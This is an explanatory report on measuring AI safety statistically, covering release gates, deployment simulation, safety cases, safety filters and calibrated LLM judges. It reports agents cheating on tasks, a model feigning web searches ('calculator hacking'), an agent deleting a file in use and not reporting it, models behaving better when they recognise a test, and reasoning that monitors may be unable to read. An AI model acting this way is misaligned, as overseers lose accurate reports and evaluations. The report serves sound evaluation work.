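A gate that allows no failures also blocks many good systems. A system with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 outputs without one. With 10,000 outputs, the company could accept up to four failures and still be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. The same system would then pass 44% of the time.

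The gate also has to specify a minimum number of outputs to test, or developers can pass it by testing fewer. A system that fails 0.2% of the time, twice the limit, has an 82% chance of producing 100 outputs without a failure.

### Predicting failure rates from real conversations

Even a perfect evaluator gives the wrong failure rate if the test prompts differ from what users will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method OpenAI developed to reduce this problem. The researchers took conversations between users and an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking, as the LLM judge, labelled these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. After release, the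 researchers applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model to check the predicted rates of misbehaviour.

They asked three questions, which correspond closely to the three gates.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did each kind of misbehaviour become more or less common? | 84% of predictions were right where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times |
| How common did it become? | Predictions were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 |
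| Did the new model misbehave in a new way? | The method would have caught the one significant new kind the researchers knew of |

OpenAI's older approach compares models on prompts that previously caused misbehaviour, and it covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, it correctly predicted the direction of change in 54% of cases, compared with 92% for the new method.

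The predicted rates were less reliable than the predicted directions. In the worst case, Williams and colleagues expected "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and found it in 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. A company with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model based on the prediction and then found it well over the limit. Most of the largest errors arose because the test setup differed from the live product, so a better evaluator would not have prevented them.

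For GPT-5.4, the method was not clearly better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It gave a more accurate rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The check after release can miss the judge's errors, because the same judge produced both the predictions and the "true" rates. If it missed half of all deceptive replies each time, the two figures could match perfectly and both be half the correct value. The researchers used judges that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

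A judge that flags 1.7 in 100,000 conversations can wrongly flag at most about 1.7 in 100,000 sound ones, so the 1% false positive rate in the earlier example is not inevitable when the failure is narrowly defined. But a low flag rate does not limit how many failures the judge misses.

Real conversations have another advantage over specially written tests, which a model may recognise and treat differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests from transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in each traditional set as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low, even if every output is labelled correctly.

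Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

### What a comparison of cheating rates can support

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores the task or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. A model's cheating rate is its average over the 25 scenarios. The tracker also measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons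 succeeds.

| Model | Cheating | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures are good evidence that Astra cheats less than Neon in scenarios like Gray Swan's. Neon's measured rate is ten times Astra's, so the detector would have to miss a far larger share of Astra's cheating than of Neon's for the true order to be reversed. The evidence that Astra cheats less than Sol is much weaker. Even with 1,000 independent runs per model, the difference would be 8 cheating runs against 11, which could easily be chance.

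A developer choosing between Astra and Neon could reasonably use this comparison. But it doesn't show that Astra will cheat on 0.8% of a company's own tasks, because the rate depends heavily on the tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had a cheating rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This figure doesn't contradict Gray Swan's, because both the models and the tasks differ, but neither figure can replace a test on the company's own work.

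An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating occurs. Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the second case, a company whose work resembles one of those two scenarios would see Neon cheat almost every time.

A low rate also does not rule out a serious incident. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A company that cannot tolerate losing such a file needs to know whether Astra ever does this, and Astra's average does not show this.

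Tools that detect cheating can also make mistakes. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its transcript-analysis tool found. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch cases the tool missed, so the confirmed count is a minimum, and NIST warns against treating its figures as absolute claims about any model.

### Safety cases and the claims in them

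A safety case combines several such results into one argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it also says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

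The main claim in a safety case rests on narrower claims, which can need different levels of evaluator validity. Suppose a company wants to release a new coding agent and makes three claims.

A release decision may depend on the claim that the new agent cheats no more often than the one it replaces. To test this, both agents do the same tasks and an LLM judge counts the runs with cheating. The comparison can be right even if the judge's counts are far too low, as long as it misses a similar share of each agent's cheating. The judge therefore needs system-level validity for this claim. If the new agent cheats more subtly and the judge misses more of its cheating, the claim can look true when it is false. Evidence that the judge ranked earlier agents correctly would not reveal this.

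*The agent reveals confidential data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.* Checking this claim requires an accurate average, usually with expert labels to correct the evaluator's bias. The evaluator's ability to rank agents is irrelevant. The test tasks must also resemble real ones. For example, an agent might leak data in 1% of tasks that involve confidential files. If 5% of test tasks but 20% of real tasks involve such files, the overall leak rate will be 0.05% in testing and 0.2% in real use.

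One genuine success disproves the claim that the agent cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help, so every run needs a correct verdict. Missing a success would leave a false claim standing, while counting a false one could lead testers to reject a true claim, for instance if the agent found the answer in a file they had left exposed. AISI warns that cheating can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. A failed attempt may also mean only that the testers gave the agent poor tools or instructions. For this reason, developers' policies commonly include a commitment not to underestimate a model's abilities, as METR found.

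AISI has tested a claim very similar to the third one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

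Twelve successes in 12 independent attempts on one network show with 95% confidence that the success rate there is at least 78%, but they give little information about how the rate varies between networks. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. A safety case could therefore still claim that Astra fails against an active security team, but that claim would need separate evidence.

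If Astra had failed all 12 times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a system cannot do something.

AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result measures the model's ability and doesn't show how the public version would respond to an attacker. OpenAI had already stopped relying on the model lacking dangerous abilities. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue in the safety case that safeguards will stop people from using it. Whether they will depends partly on how well filters judge single requests and outputs.

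### Average risk and rare disasters

One view is that a system should be released if its average risk is below a set limit. No useful system has a failure rate of zero, and no finite test could prove that one did. A limit also lets developers compare the risk of releasing a system with the risk of keeping the old one in use, which may be higher. And requiring zero failures can discourage thorough testing, since a developer who searches harder is more likely to find a failure that blocks the release.

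Critics reply that an average failure rate doesn't show how bad the failures are. Suppose one system has 200 failures per 100,000 outputs, each of which does one unit of harm. Another has 50, of which 49 do one unit of harm and one does 10,000. A company that limits the failure rate to 0.1% would block the first system and release the second, although the second does about 50 times as much harm.

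Limiting average harm instead of the number of failures would put the two systems in the right order, but the company probably couldn't measure average harm. The severe failure occurs once in 100,000 outputs, so a random test of 3,000 outputs has only a 3% chance of including it. In the other 97% of tests, the second system would look safer by average harm as well as by number of failures.

Larger tests have the same problem with rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, yet a billion conversations would produce around 100 such catastrophes.

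Attackers make rare failures more common than random tests suggest, because they can keep trying. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 0.3% of attacks on the most robust of 24 models succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers therefore have to search for severe failures as well as sample outputs. In a 2025 contest with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 specified ways, and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). Each success gives developers a specific failure to examine and fix. But the success rate of about 3% doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, and a search that finds nothing may not have been thorough enough.

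The two views conflict less in practice than in principle. A limit on the average suits fairly common failures that people can correct, such as bad advice that a user can check. For rare, irreversible failures, the average is still the right quantity in theory, but random testing cannot measure it. A developer then has to rely on targeted searches, evidence about what the system can do, and safeguards that would limit the damage.

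### When the system is newer than the evaluator's test

Every release decision concerns a new system, but the evidence about the evaluator usually comes from older systems. The evaluator's false positive rate may change because the new system writes differently. Its catch rate may fall because the new system fails in subtler ways, makes mistakes that the evaluator would also make, or learned in training to satisfy graders.

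The new system may also fail in ways the evaluator was not asked to look for. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. A judge looking only for known kinds of misbehaviour would not have checked for it, however accurately it detected the others. Williams and colleagues therefore search the simulated conversations for new problems before deciding which behaviours to measure. Their search succeeded once with a fairly common behaviour, which is limited evidence that it would find a rare one.

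Williams and colleagues use judges that often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. The researchers warn that later models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. The judges' catch rate would then fall even if the judges stayed the same.

Developers can check the catch rate by planting known failures among the new system's outputs. If the evaluator catches 90 of 100, its catch rate for failures of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. But developers can only plant failures they have thought of, which may be easier to spot than the system's own.

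It is safer to have experts label some of the unflagged outputs too. In the earlier example, experts confirmed 45 failures among the flagged outputs of a system with a 0.05% failure rate. Suppose they also check 8,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find no failures. By the rule of three, missed failures make up less than 0.04% of outputs. Adding the 0.045% already confirmed gives a total below the 0.1% limit, without any assumption about the catch rate.

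This takes about 9,000 expert labels. The evaluator misses 5 of this system's 50 failures per 100,000 outputs, so the system has about a two-thirds chance of passing. If the experts labelled 9,000 random outputs without using the evaluator, the same system would have only about a one-third chance. If the evaluator's catch rate had dropped to 40%, the experts would expect to find about five missed failures among the 8,000 unflagged outputs and would know something was wrong.

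Releasing a system in stages provides further evidence. OpenAI's staff use a new model in their own work before the public does, and the company monitors everything the model does there. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the warnings from this period for changes in behaviour, according to 日本時事新聞. But employees rarely try to misuse a model as an attacker would, so this stage tests the model's behaviour on ordinary work better than it tests its safeguards against abuse.

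## Screening individual outputs in use

Once a system is in use, its developer can run an evaluator on every output and block or replace the ones it flags. Errors that would cancel out in an average then each do harm, because a false alarm on one user's harmless question does not make up for a harmful answer that reached someone else.

Suppose a system writes one million outputs, 500 of them harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

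| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

Only 450 of the 10,445 flags are right, or about 4%. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to 1, so 1% of the harmless outputs is a far larger number than 90% of the harmful ones. If π is the base rate, here 0.05%, then

Share of flags that are right = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

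On a test set where half the outputs are harmful, 99% of the same filter's flags would be right. For half of its flags on the million outputs to be right, the filter could flag only about 0.045% of harmless outputs while catching the same share of harmful ones. The filter could still rank systems correctly by flag rate, like the evaluator in the release example.

### Choosing the threshold

The next table shows the same filter at four thresholds, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

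| Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs caught, of 500 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 488 | 49,975 | 1% |
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 349 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 228 | 100 | 70% |

Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% catches 101 more harmful outputs and adds about 89 false alarms for each. Raising it from 1% to 5% adds more than 1,000 false alarms for each extra harmful output caught.

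The right threshold for flagging an output depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful output than to flag a harmless one. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, passing an output that has a probability p of being harmful has an expected loss of k × p, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The operator should therefore flag the output when p is above 1/(1 + k). If a miss is 99 times as bad, the operator should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even if most of the flags are false alarms. The threshold also depends on what happens after a flag, since a second check usually inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

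Researchers often summarise a filter by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The filter above has an AUROC of 0.995, but a high value doesn't guarantee good results at the threshold an operator needs. For example, filter R might score 60% of harmful outputs above every harmless one and score the rest at random. Filter S might score all harmful outputs within the range of the top 5% of harmless ones, but it doesn't separate the two within that range.

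| | AUROC | Caught when 0.1% of harmless outputs are flagged | Caught when 5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter R | 0.80 | 60% | 62% |
| Filter S | 0.975 | 2% | 100% |

A service that can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 harmless outputs should use filter R, despite its much lower AUROC. AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates at which the filter would block half of all traffic. An operator should instead compare the filters' catch rates at the false positive rate the service can tolerate.

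### Error rates of filters in use

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from the company's chat service, or about 19 conversations. It also required 23.7% more computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next version, which has two stages. The first uses little compute to screen all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of queries, and presumably less, since some refusals were likely correct. This figure is only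 roughly comparable with the earlier 0.38 points, because one was measured over conversations and the other over queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can raise more false alarms because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it. Suppose that, on the million outputs, the first stage flags 98% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and the second confirms 92% of the harmful outputs it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they catch 451 harmful outputs with about 500 false alarms, while the single filter catches 450 with 9,995 false alarms. But the developer has to measure the second stage's 1% false-alarm rate on escalated outputs, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

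Anthropic's first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads internal activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses probes as a way to monitor for misuse with little extra compute.

Filters that cover more topics can intervene much more often. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged queries to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate is not comparable to a per-query rate. If each query had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, a filter would trigger in about 5% of 50-query sessions.

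An August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. The founder of a company that routes queries between models told Axios that the interventions were one reason the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude.

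A large drop in interventions can come from a better classifier or from a higher threshold. In the threshold table, moving from a 1% to a 0.1% false positive rate removes 87% of all flags but also lowers the number of harmful outputs caught from 450 to 349. Distinguishing the two causes requires comparing the catch rate before and after the change, and catch rates are hard to measure when failures are rare.

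A published error rate covers only the outputs that the filter judged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback, which about 50,000 people could access. If 10% of a system's harmful outputs bypass a filter that catches 90% of the harmful outputs it judges, the overall catch rate is 81%.

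A language model used as a filter may also decline to judge. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological designs, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences. Its error rates therefore cover only about half of the test set. If it had flagged all 43 toxin stand-ins it assessed, its reported catch rate would have been 100%, even though it had flagged fewer than half of the 100. An operator could count each refusal as a flag, but the filter would then block at least 37% of the harmless sequences.

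### When a mediocre filter still helps

A filter that catches only 60% of harmful outputs gives poor assurance about any one of them, but it still reduces the number that reach users from 500 to 200 per million. If the system replaces each flagged output with a harmless one,

Failure rate with the filter = failure rate without it × (1 − catch rate)

A system that fails 0.2% of the time would then fail 0.08% of the time, below the 0.1% release limit used earlier.

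A lower failure rate alone doesn't show that a filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, because blocking half of all outputs at random would also halve the number of failures. A filter is useful if it prevents enough harm to justify its false alarms. False alarms are easier to justify when they only lead to a second check or a slightly weaker answer.

The filter may also miss the worst failures. If five of the 500 harmful outputs do most of the damage and the filter misses all five, cutting the total to 200 achieves little. A mediocre filter is also better suited to accidental failures than to deliberate misuse, because someone who makes ten independent attempts will almost certainly get at least one harmful output past a filter that catches 60% of them.

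Adding a second filter with a 60% catch rate and blocking anything either filter flags would leave 80 harmful outputs if the filters' errors were independent, and 200 if both missed the same ones. Evaluators often share errors, so the result would probably lie in between. The second filter would also add false alarms.

Replacing an existing safeguard with a mediocre filter can let more harmful outputs reach users. If human reviewers had been catching 70% of harmful outputs and the company replaced the reviewers with the filter, the number reaching users would rise from 150 to 200.

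### Estimating the reliability of one verdict

An operator who can't check every verdict needs to know which ones to doubt. One approach is to group verdicts by the evaluator's confidence and have experts check a sample from each group. If experts agree with 150 of 200 verdicts given with about 90% confidence, a new verdict with similar confidence has about a 75% chance of being right.

LLM judges tend to be overconfident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of answers and took the probability it assigned to its verdict as its confidence. On one benchmark, the judge was right 72% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points. They reduced this gap to 9.5 points by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the probabilities.

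*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) found that for four judges on three benchmarks, confidence stated as a number separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.50. Showing the judge the two answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities it gave each answer produced a better signal. If a judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first but only 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%. That average shows the judge is very uncertain, although either order alone would suggest a confident verdict.

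### Panels that agree on the wrong answer

Many developers use several judges and take the majority verdict. The share of judges who agree seems a natural measure of reliability, but judges often share errors. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate which of a panel's verdicts are most likely to be wrong without using reference labels. They look for three warning signs:

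- The panel as a whole has no clear preference between the two answers.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' responses would predict.
- The judges' preferences shift when the answers swap places or the grading instructions change.

The researchers fit a statistical model that separates the panel's shared preference from each judge's habits and from the effect of each change in conditions. They then express each warning sign as a percentile, z, relative to other unlabelled items, and combine the three:

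Risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁) × (1 − z₂) × (1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

For example, percentiles of 84%, 78% and 75% give a risk of 0.79. A single percentile very close to 100% is enough to make the risk high.

On Chatbot Arena data, the verdict of a panel of 17 judges disagreed with the human preference on 34.3% of items. The disagreement rate was 19.5% in the half of items with the lowest risk, compared with 25.2% in the half where the judges agreed most strongly. The rate in the higher-risk half was therefore about 49%, barely better than chance.

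In one case, every judge preferred answer A but the human label was B. The first two warning signs were unremarkable, at the 65th and 48th percentiles, but the judges' preferences were extremely sensitive to the order of the answers, which gave the item a risk of 0.97. Ba and colleagues also compared only items on which the judges had cast identical votes, which the vote count alone cannot separate. In these comparisons, a wrong verdict had a higher risk than a right one about 69% of the time.

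The method cannot detect every shared error. If all the judges confidently prefer longer answers, whatever the order or instructions, all three warning signs can be low while the panel is wrong. Ba and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low risk as a guarantee of correctness. The risk also only ranks verdicts, so a developer still needs labels to measure the error rate among the "safer" ones, which was 19.5%. Some of those apparent errors may reflect unusual human votes.

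### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Selective judging uses labels to choose a confidence threshold that keeps errors among the accepted verdicts below a chosen limit.

1. People label a random sample of cases, called the calibration set.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each case.
3. A program finds the lowest confidence threshold that meets the error limit with an allowance for chance.
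4. In use, the developer accepts verdicts above the threshold and sends the others to a stronger judge or a person.

Jung and colleagues start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate, and they stop before it exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10% and the calibration set has 500 cases.

| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
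|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9.5% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 11% |

The developer would use 0.9. The lower threshold also has an observed error rate below 10%, but that could easily be luck.

Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement with people in a test on Chatbot Arena data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on about 78% of all cases. The researchers put two cheaper models in front of it and escalated a case only when the previous judge was not confident enough. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this method accepted verdicts on an average of 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of splits. Setting GPT-4 Turbo's confidence threshold from its observed error rate, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only 54% of splits. The method also tended to set aside cases that people found hard, since human annotators agreed with one another less on those cases (82%) than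 on the accepted ones (90%).

The SCOPE method uses a simpler rule. If α is the target error rate, it picks the lowest confidence threshold for which

Wrong verdicts ≤ α × accepted verdicts − 1

With a 10% target, the threshold of 0.8 in the table would now qualify, because 24 is less than 29. SCOPE can so accept more verdicts, but its guarantee is weaker, as explained below. On MT-Bench, excluding comparisons that people called ties, four judges were wrong on 22% to 27% of cases when they had to answer every one. With a 10% target, SCOPE kept the average error rate just under 10% by accepting 25% to 54% of their verdicts. With a 5% target, it accepted only 2% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 7% of the largest judge's.

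These results also show the limits of AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-14B had a higher AUROC than Llama 3.1 70B (0.777 against 0.744) and almost the same accuracy. But at the 10% target, SCOPE accepted a smaller share of Qwen's verdicts than of Llama's (50% against 54%).

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks a fact that it could look up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore adds a web search before escalation. If the judge's confidence that an answer is correct is below one threshold, it judges again with search results, and a second threshold determines whether to accept the new verdict. With a 20% error target, this raised one judge's share of accepted verdicts on a set of factual questions from 7% to 82%. But searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases,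 and with a 5% target, most judges accepted almost no verdicts on the harder question sets.

When there are more than two candidate answers, the judge can narrow them down without choosing one. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) proposes producing a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the answer people prefer, and picking a single winner only when a further test supports it.

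Fewer errors may not justify more escalation. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) scores a judge by adding its share of wrong verdicts to c times its share of abstentions, where c is how bad an abstention is relative to an error. In one test, removing the randomness from a judge's answers reduced wrong verdicts by 12.8 percentage points but increased abstentions by 14.7 points. By the central estimate, the change was worthwhile if an abstention was less than 87% as bad as an error. After allowing for chance, the evidence clearly favored the change only if an abstention was less than about 17% as bad.

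### Why the guarantee doesn't certify a single verdict

The guarantees in this research concern error rates over many cases, not the probability that a particular verdict is right. Jung and colleagues' method keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below the target for at least 90% of the calibration sets a developer might draw. SCOPE's guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as cases, so a developer with an unlucky set could get an error rate above the target.

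Suppose a judge's 1,000 accepted verdicts include 900 on everyday questions, of which 45 are wrong, and 100 on medical questions, of which 55 are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, as promised, but more than half of the medical verdicts are wrong. A developer can calibrate separately for medical questions if there are enough labels for them, but the same problem can recur among kinds of medical question.

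The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from some models and judging answers from others. Their method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. Repeating the searches in the web-search method about three months later changed many of the pages found, but error rates stayed below the target. Larger changes, such as a system that fails in new ways or users who try to get past a filter, could still break the guarantees.

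When harms are rare, a limit on wrong verdicts is not enough. In the example of one million outputs, a program that passed everything would be wrong on only 0.05%, so it would meet a 10% limit without escalating anything. A safety filter needs a separate limit on the share of harmful outputs it misses. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, a developer must test the filter on about 60 harmful outputs, and it must catch them all. A random sample would need about 120,000 outputs to include that many. Developers can collect harmful examples in other ways, such as writing them, but the calibration set then no longer resembles real traffic, so the guarantee no longer applies.
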